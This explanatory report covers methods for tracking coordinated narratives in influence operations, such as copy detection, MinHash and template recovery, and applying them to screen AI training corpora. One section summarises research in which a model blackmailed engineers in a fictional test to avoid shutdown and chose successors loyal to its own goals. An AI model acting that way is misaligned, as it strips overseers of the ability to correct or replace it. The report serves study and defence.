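# Tracking narratives in influence operations, and screening AI training text with the same methods

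## What a narrative is, and why repeated narratives matter for AI training

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift what an audience believes, often while hiding who is behind it. Governments ran them long before the internet. During the Second World War, a British radio station called Gustav Siegfried Eins told German soldiers that party officials lived in luxury while the troops froze. A recent Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, cloned at least 17 websites, including those of Bild and The Guardian, to publish its own articles. *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives* (Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek, 2026) describes both cases and finds that they share much the same building blocks: invented betrayal by elites, shifted blame, and the swapping of good and evil.

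Researchers who track influence campaigns look for messages that many texts share. They search for copied sentences, group passages that tell the same story, and trace who published it first. The same methods may also help screen the text used to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn from enormous collections of web text, so a campaign that repeats one message across the web may also repeat it in the training text.

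Here, coordination means publishing the same message by arrangement. It can be open, as when a trade association sends its members a text to post, or covert, as when one office runs two hundred fake accounts. The message can be true. Schneider and colleagues use a common three-way division: disinformation is false and meant to harm, misinformation is false without that intent, and malinformation is real information used to do harm. The European Union's diplomatic service defines foreign information manipulation as a "pattern of behavior", most of it legal. Under that definition, a fact-check cannot settle whether a text belongs to an operation, because that depends on how the text came to be published.

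### Topic, claim, stance and narrative

Take the subject of AI and electricity. As a topic it covers grid engineering, chip design, nuclear power and a good deal else. "Data centres raise household bills" is a claim, and an economist with the right figures could check it. A passage also has a stance: it may be for, against or neutral towards its subject, so a consumer group may assert the claim while an industry newsletter denies it. A narrative is a claim or storyline that many texts repeat. It is narrower than a topic and wider than a single sentence. Here it might run: technology companies take the power, politicians wave them through, and families pay. (The example is a live one; a later section looks at a campaign about data centres.)

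Much of what distinguishes one storyline from another is the roles it gives people. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (Das, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) labels the groups in a news passage as heroes, threats or victims. Its method then penalises putting two passages in the same cluster if they give the same people conflicting roles or take different stances. In the electricity case, a story in which families are the victims of data centres and one in which obstructive councils are the threat to local jobs would share most of their vocabulary, but the penalty would push them towards different clusters. The method is meant to close a gap between communication scholars, who treat a narrative as a shared way of making sense of events, and computer scientists, who assemble it from verbs, objects and names and seldom capture the judgement it expresses.

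Large-scale tracking systems mostly use a simpler definition of narrative. Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2023), in *Specious Sites*, followed 1,334 unreliable news websites through most of 2022 and defined a narrative as "collections of documents that seek to address the same event or issue". They took the wording from earlier work on news, including the Event Registry, whose examples are a skydiver's jump from a balloon and the Boston Marathon bombings. A narrative in this sense is narrower than a topic, so "US funds Ukrainian War" and "Russia attacks Ukraine" count as two narratives.

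The news definition also ignores stance. Hanley and colleagues give an example of two matched passages about the 2022 search of Donald Trump's estate. The first reports an investigation into classified records, and the second describes a raid on a "pretext" to terrorise a political rival. The match is useful to a fact-checker who wants everything published about the search, but someone studying what a reader learns from a body of text would call these two narratives. The definition is also hard to apply to many claims about AI, such as "Intelligent machines will turn on their makers", because it relies on a date and a place, and these claims don't describe an event that has either.

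### How web pages become training text

A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Developers build many of these corpora from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 release alone holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

The archive samples the web unevenly. According to Common Crawl, its crawler prioritizes addresses close to the core of the link network and obeys site owners who ask crawlers to stay away. A newspaper that shuts crawlers out therefore disappears from new crawls, while a well-linked propaganda site that lets them in remains. The archive stores each page as the raw server response, a file of metadata and links, and plain text.

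To turn this into training text, a developer lists the archive files it wants, downloads them, unpacks the individual pages and extracts the readable text. NVIDIA's *Common Crawl*, a guide to the company's own software, describes these four stages. Developers then usually discard menus, spam, pages in unwanted languages and pages that score badly on some measure of quality. Next they deduplicate the text, which means keeping one copy of each repeated document and dropping the rest. Software can find exact copies by computing a short fingerprint for each document, and near-copies by comparing the short runs of words that documents share.

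Deduplication makes influence campaigns harder to find in training data. It may leave only one copy of an article that was pasted on 500 sites, and removing the duplicates also removes the plainest sign of coordination. If the article was reworded for each site, all 500 versions may reach the model because they no longer look like copies.

### Measuring whether two texts match

The usual unit for measuring copied text is the five-gram, a run of five consecutive words. "New data centres raise household electricity bills" has seven words and contains three five-grams, the first of which is "new data centres raise household". Replacing "household" with "family" changes all three, because each includes that word. In a long article, replacing one word changes at most five five-grams out of hundreds, so the method works well on lightly edited long texts but badly on short ones.

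An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that represents the meaning of a passage rather than its wording. A trained model produces these lists so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. If a model used only two numbers, "Data centres raise household bills" might become (0.9, 0.1), "server farms push up what families pay" (0.8, 0.2), and a football report (0.1, 0.9). The first two passages have similar numbers even though they share no words.

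Cosine similarity puts a figure on that closeness. For two lists of numbers a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The two sentences about bills score 0.99 against each other, and the first scores 0.22 against the football report.

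The formula also works on plain word counts, where it runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). "Data centres raise household bills" and "data centres do not raise household bills" contradict each other, but they share five words and their word-count vectors have lengths √5 and √7, so they score 5/√35, or about 0.85. Embeddings reduce this problem but do not remove it, as the pair of passages about the Trump search shows.

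Precision and recall also describe how well a search has worked. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the tool found. If 10 passages in a collection carry a narrative and a tool flags 8 passages, 6 of them correctly, its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 here. A looser threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. Small error rates matter at the scale of a web crawl, because a tool that wrongly flags one page in a thousand would produce about two million false alarms on the October 2026 release.

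### What models learn from text about AI

Any narrative in a training corpus can affect a model's output about the world. For example, researchers have found text from Chinese state media in training data, in a study discussed in a later section. Narratives about AI raise an extra concern because they describe the role the model will later be given.

Pretraining text contains few examples of AI assistants speaking for themselves. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, an open pretraining corpus of 383 billion tokens, and it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in the newer corpus Dolma. It occurs thousands of times per billion tokens in two collections of text for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to behave as an assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which made these counts, concludes that the talking machines in pretraining text are mostly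 depictions rather than machines speaking for themselves. People wrote most of those depictions, and many are about machines that lie or rebel.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such depictions shape a model's behaviour. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), each on 500 billion tokens of general web text and 50 billion of selected material. They trained one version on ordinary text. For the second, they removed documents about AI using a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they added about 1% of synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other.

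The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model must design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Tice and colleagues call the second choice misaligned, meaning that the AI acts against what its developers intend. They produced synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the questions but none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect would extend to those questions too.

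| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-back questions. The bad stories moved the score by six points on the matching questions and not at all on the held-back ones. The second row is perhaps the most interesting for narrative tracking because it concerns text that people really published. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, including neutral explanation, so the drop from 45% to 31% cannot be attributed specifically to removing hostile narratives.

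Post-training narrowed some gaps between the models but not others. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the model trained on stories of good conduct. The model trained on stories of bad conduct behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for later training to target. If that is right, a hostile narrative in a corpus does not straightforwardly produce a hostile model.

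In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a stronger system, a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One version was trained on roughly 340 million tokens of the good stories, one on as many tokens of the bad stories, and one on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The three models ranked in the expected order on the original questions, but with smaller gaps than before. That order did not hold on tests closer to real use. The good-story and bad-story models behaved alike on all but two of the chat tests, and the bad-story model did better on one of those two. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

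Anthropic's results point the other way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why an earlier Claude model would blackmail engineers in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The paper's explanation is that, in a situation its safety training had not covered, the model fell back on expectations about AIs learned in pretraining, many of them probably from science fiction. In partial support of this, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Training on documents about the company's written principles for Claude, together with stories of admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. The two laboratories differed in their documents, later training and tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

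Later training may easily undo the effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional shipping charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same answer. Where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, that fell to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. The experiment used a simple invented world and mostly one training run per condition, but it is a reason not to infer a model's behaviour from its corpus.

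The relevant text may not mention AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that picked up traits from a few thousand stories about human characters, which a search for words such as "robot" or "chatbot" would miss. One remedy is to train models on invented stories of good behaviour, but the essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that very capable models might come to mistrust developers who train them this way.

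The experiments make it likely that text about AI shifts a model's expectations before post-training. They are much weaker evidence that an ordinary influence campaign would change how a finished product behaves. None of them trained a model on text from a real campaign, and the amounts of text were large. A campaign of 10,000 articles at 700 tokens each comes to 7 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues added 5 billion in pretraining alone. Kutasov and colleagues did see an effect from only 14 million tokens of stories, but they gave them to the model in one block after pretraining, rather than scattered through a web crawl. The case for screening a corpus therefore rests on a plausible risk of unknown size, and a first step towards estimating it would be to measure how much coordinated text about AI the corpora contain.

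Coordination is hard to detect in training text because investigators who expose influence operations rely heavily on evidence from outside the text, such as who registered a web address, which accounts posted within the same minute, and what is in a platform's own records. A pretraining corpus keeps almost none of this evidence. A typical document is plain text with, at best, a web address and the date a crawler visited, which may be years after publication. It is therefore unclear how much anyone can learn about coordination from the words alone.

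## Finding copied text

Copying is the kind of coordination that is easiest to see in the text itself. Two reporters who write independently about the same speech will share names, dates and a few stock phrases, but rarely a run of forty words. Investigators use the term "copypasta" for text that many accounts or sites paste with few or no changes. Most tools for finding it clean the text, convert each document into a form that a computer can compare, score pairs of documents for similarity, group the ones that match, and then link the authors who published them.

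*Text Similarity Analysis* (2024), a two-page paper from the US State Department, describes one such tool. The software takes in thousands of news articles or social media posts and turns each into a list of numbers, which can be word counts or embeddings, as the analyst chooses. It then computes cosine similarities and keeps the pairs that score above a threshold the analyst sets between 0 and 1. It groups the matching texts, and from these groups it can list linked authors, weighting each link by the number of similar texts the two authors published. Analysts can then drop the light links, such as a link of weight 1 between two accounts that once posted the same joke, and look at the rest.

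The description illustrates the choice between word counts and embeddings with sentences about the war in Ukraine. "Russia is bombing Ukraine" and "Russia continues bombing the Ukraine region" share three words, which gives a word-count score of 0.61. "Russia is attacking the Donbas region" shares two words with the first sentence and scores 0.41. Embeddings would rate all three as close. The State Department therefore generally prefers word counts for finding duplicates and embeddings for finding similar ideas. But word counts ignore order, so "Ukraine is bombing Russia" would score a perfect 1 against "Russia is bombing Ukraine". The document reports no error rate and recommends no threshold, so two analysts could run the tool on the same posts and draw quite different networks.

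### Cleaning and scoring

The cleaning a text needs depends on its source. In *Unmasking information manipulation*, Richard, Giordani and colleagues (2023) deleted links and mentions of other users from tweets, then dropped any message shorter than 30 letters as too short to be informative. Before comparing spelling, they also removed emojis, punctuation and spaces and put everything in lower case, which made the least disguised copies identical.

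False matches between web pages come mostly from menus, cookie notices and advertisements. Two unrelated articles on one site may share 300 words of navigation text, and a copy detector will count that as a match. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl releases. They found that Common Crawl's ready-made plain text kept too much boilerplate such as menus, so they extracted the articles from the raw pages instead.

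The next step is to cut each document into five-grams. A common score for two sets of five-grams is their Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The top line counts the distinct five-grams that both documents contain, and the bottom line counts those that appear in either. An article of 400 words has 396 five-grams. If an editor replaces 11 well-spaced words, each replacement changes five of them. The two versions share 341 of 451 distinct five-grams, an overlap of 0.76. If the editor replaces 34 words in this way, about one in twelve, the overlap drops to 0.40, although a reader would still recognise the article.

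Cosine similarity, computed on five-gram counts, is less sensitive than Jaccard overlap to differences in document length. If a website pastes the whole 400-word article into a page with 1,600 words of other text, the Jaccard overlap is only 396/1,996, or 0.20, while the cosine similarity is 0.45 (assuming that no five-gram occurs twice). This matters on the web because a crawled page often combines several items.

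Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, used five-gram cosine similarity to look for Chinese state-authored text in web pages, and counted pairs scoring 0.2 or higher as matches. To check this cut-off, two research assistants read a sample of pairs and judged whether the shared wording showed copying, either from one document to the other or from a third source to both. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, and both figures rose at higher scores. The assistants agreed on 88.2% of all the pairs they read. Most of the matched web pages shared only sections with the state text. The same cut-off may not suit other material, such as English forum posts.

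### Searching without comparing every pair

The State Department says its tool's main limitation is speed and memory, because the software has to compare each text with all the others. A thousand messages make about 500,000 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. Richard and colleagues timed five ways of comparing spelling on a single processor core. For 1,000 messages, the fastest took 2 minutes 40 seconds and the slowest seven and a half hours. Even with the fastest method, a million messages would take that core about five years.

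MinHash, a technique that the computer scientist Andrei Broder published in 1997, makes the search practical. It uses hash functions, which turn any piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The software applies the same hash function to every distinct five-gram in two documents and keeps the smallest number from each document. Every distinct five-gram across the two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, and the two kept numbers match only if that five-gram occurs in both documents. The probability of a match is therefore the number of shared five-grams divided by the total number of distinct five-grams across both documents, which is the Jaccard overlap.

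One such number is a very crude test. With 112 different hash functions, each document gets a signature of 112 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates the documents' overlap. Signatures make each comparison quicker but don't reduce the number of pairs to compare, so the software uses banding to rule out most pairs. It cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers, files the document under the contents of each band, and treats two documents as a possible match only if all r numbers agree in at least one band.

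If the overlap is s, one number agrees with probability s, and a whole band agrees with probability s^r. The band therefore fails with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of catching the pair is what remains:

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Penedo and colleagues used 14 bands of 8 numbers, aiming at documents that are at least 75% similar. At an overlap of 0.75, a single band agrees about one time in ten, and the 14 bands together catch about 77% of pairs. An older setting, from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), has 450 bands of 20 numbers, or 9,000 numbers for each document. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes the same setting. The formula gives these chances of a match:

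| Jaccard overlap | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.9% | under 0.001% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99% |

The larger signature separates near-copies from other pairs more sharply but takes much more computing. Both settings almost always miss the 400-word article with 34 changed words, and both miss the article pasted whole into a long page. This is acceptable for developers, who mainly want to remove nearly identical pages. It is a serious gap for someone looking for a campaign, because an operator can get past the filter by changing only about one word in twelve. Smaller bands would catch more of these pairs but also produce many more false candidates to check.

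MinHash finds only likely matches, which some developers then verify. The pipeline for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented language model, first removes exact copies. It then runs MinHash and computes the true Jaccard overlap of the candidate matches, before removing repeated boilerplate passages. The MinHash stage removed about a quarter of 12.7 billion documents.

Penedo and colleagues, like the State Department, group the matched pairs by chaining them. If A matches C and B matches C, all three join one group, even if A and B do not match each other. Chaining helps when each site edits the previous site's version, because it keeps the first and last versions in the same group. But it can also join two unrelated articles through a page that reprints both, which is one reason for an analyst to read a group before drawing conclusions from its size.

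Deduplication does not always reduce such a group to one document. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 releases. This left 4 trillion tokens, and a model trained on them was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. Deduplicating each release separately kept 20 trillion tokens and produced a better model. An article that stays online for years can therefore appear in FineWeb many times. The Olmo 3 pipeline splits its documents into 32 portions and runs MinHash within each, so near-copies in different portions can also survive.

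A developer can also delete the copies and keep a record of them. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, stores a weight for each surviving document, which rises with the size of its duplicate group. Its software can instead keep all the copies and label their groups. Someone searching for campaigns could start from the largest groups. But the corpus caps the weight for very large groups, on the grounds that they indicate spam or boilerplate, and a big propaganda campaign would probably look similar.

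### Copies, rewordings and translations

Richard and colleagues work at VIGINUM, the French government agency that watches for foreign digital interference. They wanted to know whether a campaign repeats its messages and how it changes them. Their "3-Delta" method measures three distances between two posts.

The spelling distance is the number of letters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one post into the other, divided by the length of the longer post. The meaning distance comes from the angle between the posts' embeddings, produced by a model that handles 16 languages. The language distance is 0 if the posts are in the same language and 1 otherwise. A pair whose spelling is close enough counts as copypasta. If the spelling differs but the meaning is close, the pair counts as a rewording if the posts are in the same language and a translation if not. All other pairs count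 as unrelated.

To set the thresholds, Richard and colleagues built a test collection from 100 English tweets about disasters, 100 French book reviews and 100 news headlines. They used ChatGPT to make ten light edits of each message, such as adding emojis or hashtags, and ten free rewordings, and used DeepL to translate it into other languages. With 3,000 random pairs as controls, the collection had 12,000 pairs. The best spelling threshold was 0.31, meaning that a copy may differ in up to 31% of its letters. The best meaning threshold was 0.33, equivalent to a cosine similarity of about 0.51. With these settings, the method correctly labelled over 98% of the translations and controls and over 93% of the copies and rewordings. Most of the errors were between copies and rewordings, and for some of those pairs either label would have been reasonable.

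These results are good, but the test was fairly easy. The accuracy figures come from the same pairs that were used to set the thresholds, and the controls were messages picked at random from the same source. Messages from two strangers complaining independently about the same delayed train would be much harder to tell from copied text, and the test included no pairs designed to be like that.

Richard and colleagues then applied the method to real tweets. In 2021 Twitter removed 277 accounts that had spread the Venezuelan government's official narratives, and published their posts. The researchers used the posts from January to June 2021, which after cleaning came to 21,071 tweets from 239 accounts. To reduce false alarms, they tightened the meaning threshold to 0.2, a cosine similarity of about 0.81. They also ignored accounts that only repeated themselves. The method linked 2,159 tweets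 from 177 accounts, through 9,381 copies, 1,047 rewordings and 7,887 translations.

The experiment found two groups of accounts. A tight group of 17 posted only about Alex Saab, a businessman linked to the Venezuelan government, and copied and translated messages about equally often. The other group, of 152 accounts, copied and reworded messages about Mexican politicians, alcoholic drinks and the television series "The Walking Dead". Richard and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different operators or used different software. An earlier investigation of hashtags and mentions had found the same two groups. Evidence from outside the text gave the final confirmation, as the 17 accounts had all opened between 4 and 9 May 2021 and posted at fixed hours. Twitter had already judged every account in the data to be part of an operation, so the experiment cannot show how often the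 method would wrongly flag ordinary users.

Embeddings can also detect copied text if the similarity threshold is tight. Shafin and Carbunar (2025), in *Duplicating Deceit*, studied 5,493 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that had posted copies of false claims identified by AltNews, an Indian fact-checking organisation. To find out what else these accounts copied, they collected up to 3,200 of each account's latest posts. After filtering, they had 5.07 million posts in Hindi and English.

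Shafin and Carbunar's software grouped tweets whose embeddings lay within a fixed distance of each other. They chose the distance by trying several values on 7,053 tweets they had already sorted by hand under 433 fact-checks. The best value gave 427 groups and misplaced only nine tweets. On the full collection, the software found 172,589 groups containing 514,958 tweets. The groups averaged three tweets, though 3,357 had ten or more. Shafin and Carbunar read 200 groups chosen at random, and all consisted of duplicates. A common shortcut, which compares each tweet only with the next ten posted, found 42,820 duplicates in the same data, about a twelfth as many.

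They linked any two accounts that had at least ten duplicated tweets in common. This left 1,366 accounts in 62 communities. Most belonged to nine large communities, six of them leaning towards the governing Bharatiya Janata Party and two towards the opposition Congress party. None mixed supporters of both parties. Fewer than 1% of the 5,493 accounts looked automated, although the test was deliberately strict and probably missed some.

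People, then, appear to do most of this copying. It is unclear whether anyone organises them, because a party office that hands out tweets and loyal supporters who paste whatever they like would both produce communities of this kind. Duplicated text is also not necessarily false. When the researchers fact-checked 200 long-running groups on controversial subjects, 53 contained misinformation that AltNews had not reported, another 34 contained abuse, and the remaining 113 contained neither.

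### Wire stories, press releases and boilerplate

Most copying on the web is innocent. News agencies sell the same story to hundreds of papers, and trade sites paste company press releases unchanged. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable index of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, keeps duplicates so that researchers can follow a passage from site to site. It offers the same search for finding coordinated operations and for measuring how much newspapers rely on wire services.

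Headlines are a poor guide to whether two articles are the same. *Sampling the News Producers* (2018), which introduced a large collection of news articles, found an Associated Press report that Fox News had run almost word for word under a much angrier headline. Most of the closely matching pairs in the collection were articles by the same author on two sites. In a less innocent case, the website True Pundit took 60 full articles from The Daily Caller in one month.

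Dates can rule out some apparent cases of copying. *Rewrite the News* (2026) used software to find sentences that one news agency had taken from foreign agencies, and it matched 8,432 pairs. In more than half of them, the supposed copy was published before the agency received the supposed original. Removing those left 4,004 pairs. Only 4.4% of the reuse involved a single source sentence and a single copied sentence, because editors had usually merged, split or paraphrased several. A search for exact strings would miss much of this reuse, and a search for similar sentences that ignored dates would often misidentify which text came first.

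Ordinary articles also copy text, so a search for copied text produces a larger share of false alarms when propaganda is rarer. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined articles from an AI-driven influence campaign, after removing outright duplicates. Nearly 10% shared more than half their sentences with another article in the set, against 2.5% in a comparison corpus. The two collections clearly differ, but sentence overlap would be a weak test of whether a single article is propaganda. Among 100,000 articles, 1,000 of them propaganda, a test with these rates would flag about 100 propaganda articles and 2,475 ordinary ones, so 96% of its alarms would be false.

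### Government scripts in Chinese newspapers

Researchers have an unusual chance to separate ordered copying from voluntary copying in China, because some of the orders have leaked. The Communist Party's Publicity Department tells newspapers to carry particular articles, often from the state news agency Xinhua. Papers also choose to reprint Xinhua stories, as papers everywhere do with wire copy. Waight, Yuan and colleagues set out to distinguish the two in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025). They call the ordered kind "scripted propaganda", meaning government-authored articles that newspapers must reprint with light changes.

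SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary from a Stanford University research centre, describes a study whose main collection held more than 11 million articles published between 2012 and 2022 by 46 local newspapers, some run by the Party and some commercial. The researchers looked for groups of closely similar articles that appeared in at least 10 of the papers on the same day. They used sports and weather reports to gauge ordinary syndication, and these rarely formed such large groups. They also checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked directives collected by the website China Digital Times.

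On 90% of days in the period, the vast majority of Party newspapers carried at least some scripted articles. On sensitive days, scripts could make up 30% of the articles in major papers. Over the decade, the scripted share of Party front pages rose from about 5% to about 20%, and individual papers changed the scripts less and less. Commercial papers also carried scripted articles.

Subject matter alone would not have identified these articles. According to SCCEI, scripts made up 40.6% of articles about diplomacy and 4.1% of those about everyday livelihood issues, and one from May 2012 was a factual-sounding report on heavy rain. In a wider set of 708 newspapers, fewer than 50 articles a day mentioned COVID-19 in the weeks before the Wuhan lockdown, and nearly all of them were scripted. Many of these scripts reported case counts and treatments, so checking the numbers would not have shown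 a reader that the government had chosen what to print.

The ten-paper rule would miss a script sent only to the papers of one province, and it could wrongly count a major Xinhua story that ten editors chose freely. The leaked directives support the general pattern, but they can confirm that a particular article was ordered only if its own directive leaked. The threshold also depends on Chinese conditions. Where most local papers subscribe to the same news agency, ten of them might well print the same football report on the same morning, so a researcher would have to reset the threshold using local examples of ordinary syndication. The rule needs every article's publication date and a fixed list of newspapers, so it cannot be applied to a training corpus that has kept only one undated copy of a script.

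Even in China, a match with government text does not prove that anyone ordered its use. Waight, Yang and colleagues examined their matched web pages and concluded that the overlap probably came more often from writers who had picked up the standard official phrases for discussing politics than from reprinted scripts. Such phrases can spread without a directive.

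## Recovering templates and talking points

A search for copied text works only if the copies share enough wording. An operator can easily keep them from doing so by writing a template, which is a comment with gaps (slots), and having software fill each slot from a list of synonyms. The wording around the slots stays the same, but the words in them differ from copy to copy. With enough slots, hardly any two copies are identical.

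### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million public comments on the proposal. The data scientist Jeff Kao analysed them in a HackerNoon article (2017).

Kao first set aside the exact duplicates, which left 2,955,182 different texts. Many of those differed by only a few characters or a signature, so he used embeddings to group them by meaning and found nearly 150 groups. The largest group in favour of repeal stood out because its comments were almost all different but made the same points in the same tone, in slightly stilted English. When he lined them up, he saw that software had swapped synonyms in and out of a single text. About 1.3 million comments fitted the pattern.

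The news site Quartz printed the template. Each comment would "urge", "recommend" or "ask" the FCC to "rescind", "overturn" or "undo" the rules, and "a light-touch approach" in one comment became "a market-based policy" or "a hands-off framework" in others. With around 20 slots and three options in each, the template could produce 3^20 versions, or about 3.5 billion. Kao also found around 100,000 comments from a similar template that supported the rules. Another statement against the rules appeared word for word more than 800,000 times, and Quartz could not tell whether software or enthusiastic supporters had sent it.

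A template shows that texts have a common source, but not whether the people who supposedly signed them agreed to do so, because a campaign group could offer its real supporters the same choice of phrases. In this case the evidence of fraud came from outside the text. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, a 2019 investigation, traced Kao's comments to a batch of 1.9 million that a consultancy called Media Bridge had uploaded on behalf of a broadband industry group. Of the email addresses in the batch, 94% belonged to victims of a single data breach. The overlap with that breach didn't exceed 50% for any other large uploader. Media Bridge denied any fraud and said that most Americans appear in some breached database.

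*New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), an Associated Press story, reports the main findings of a wider investigation that the Attorney General published in 2021. Nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. The industry group had spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of them, and one 19-year-old in California had submitted over 7.7 million for the other side. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" by the firms that collected the names.

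Kao's templated comments amount to only about 15% of the industry's 8.5 million. Much of the rest was duplicate text, which is easy to find but looks exactly like an honest form letter. To estimate the views of people who wrote their own comments, Kao set aside every duplicate and every group, which left fewer than 800,000 comments, and read a random sample of 1,000. Only three clearly favoured repeal. The sample excludes form letters, however, which supporters of repeal may have preferred to sign.

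### How a template gets past deduplication

Ordinary deduplication has trouble with templates because one template can produce many versions. For example, a 60-word comment with six one-word slots, ten words apart, and five options for each slot has 5^6, or 15,625, possible versions.

The comment contains 56 five-grams. Each slot falls inside five of them, so 30 five-grams contain a slot and the other 26 never change. Two random versions have the same word in a given slot one time in five, which on average preserves another six five-grams. The two versions therefore share about 32 of their 56 five-grams:

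cosine similarity ≈ 32 / 56 ≈ 0.57

Jaccard overlap ≈ 32 / (56 + 56 − 32) = 32 / 80 = 0.40

A search with the cosine cut-off of 0.2 that Waight, Yang and colleagues used would easily find these two comments. It would even find two versions that differ in all six slots, which score 0.46. The MinHash settings that Penedo and colleagues used, which are tuned to a Jaccard overlap of 75%, would catch only about one random pair in thirty.

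Chaining matches together can make up for some of this. Among 100 random versions, each would match about three others by chance, and software that chains those matches could put most of the versions into one group. If the software also checks the true overlap and requires at least 75%, it accepts only pairs that differ in a single slot. Those pairs are rare among 100 versions, so most of the copies would stay in the corpus.

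The real net neutrality template was harder to find than this. It had some 20 slots in about 70 words, or one every three or four words, so nearly every five-gram contained at least one. Even a generous search for shared five-grams would have found few matches. Kao found that grouping by meaning caught these comments where ordinary string matching would have worked poorly.

### Working back to the template

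Kao recovered the template partly by eye. In *INFOSHIELD*, Lee, Vajiac and colleagues (2021) describe software that automates the whole process. They built it to find groups of similar escort advertisements, which can indicate that one person controls several trafficking victims, and also tested it on Twitter bots.

The software first sorts the documents into rough groups. It scores every phrase of up to five words, with high scores for those that are common in one document but rare in the collection. It keeps the top-scoring phrases for each document and puts two documents in the same group if they share even one. This groups some unrelated texts together, but the software doesn't have to compare every document with every other.

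Within each group, the software picks a document and looks for others that it could describe more briefly as edited versions of the first than as separate texts. It lines these up word by word, much as biologists align DNA sequences. To choose the template's words, it tries different cut-offs for how many documents must contain a word, and uses the one that gives the shortest overall description. Including a word that only two of fifty documents contain means recording 48 exceptions, but including too few words means spelling out most of each document separately. Finally, the software marks a slot where the documents vary if that shortens the description further.

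This is the principle of minimum description length. The best set of templates is the one with the lowest total cost in bits:

C = C(M) + C(D | M)

C(M) is the length of the encoded templates, and C(D | M) is the length of the encoded documents once the templates are known.

Suppose the 60-word comment comes from a collection that uses 4,096 different words, so that naming any one of them takes 12 bits. Without a template, each comment takes 60 × 12 = 720 bits, and 100 comments take about 72,000. Storing the template, including the positions of its slots, takes about 775 bits. Each comment then needs 84 bits for its six slot words and about 74 for bookkeeping, so the total for 100 comments is around 16,600 bits, less than a quarter of the original size. The template would save space even with only two comments. If those two comments were unrelated, however, it would increase the total, because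 the software would have to record nearly every word as a correction.

The analyst doesn't have to choose a similarity threshold, which removes one source of disagreement between investigators. The output is also easy to read. In a group of 23 Spanish tweets, 22 were identical and one had a few extra words. The software treated those words as one-off corrections and produced a template with no slots. In another group, it found a fixed opening about the week's most popular stories on a public relations site, followed by slots for the stories themselves.

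Lee and colleagues tested the software on two collections of tweets, each with equal numbers of genuine accounts and spambots. It achieved 93% precision and 91% recall on the first, and 97% precision and 89% recall on the second. On escort advertisements labelled by experts, precision was 85% but recall only 51%. Those labels were unreliable, since 40% of the exact duplicates had conflicting ones. The software processed four million tweets in about eight hours on a laptop, so speed is not the main obstacle to using the method on larger collections.

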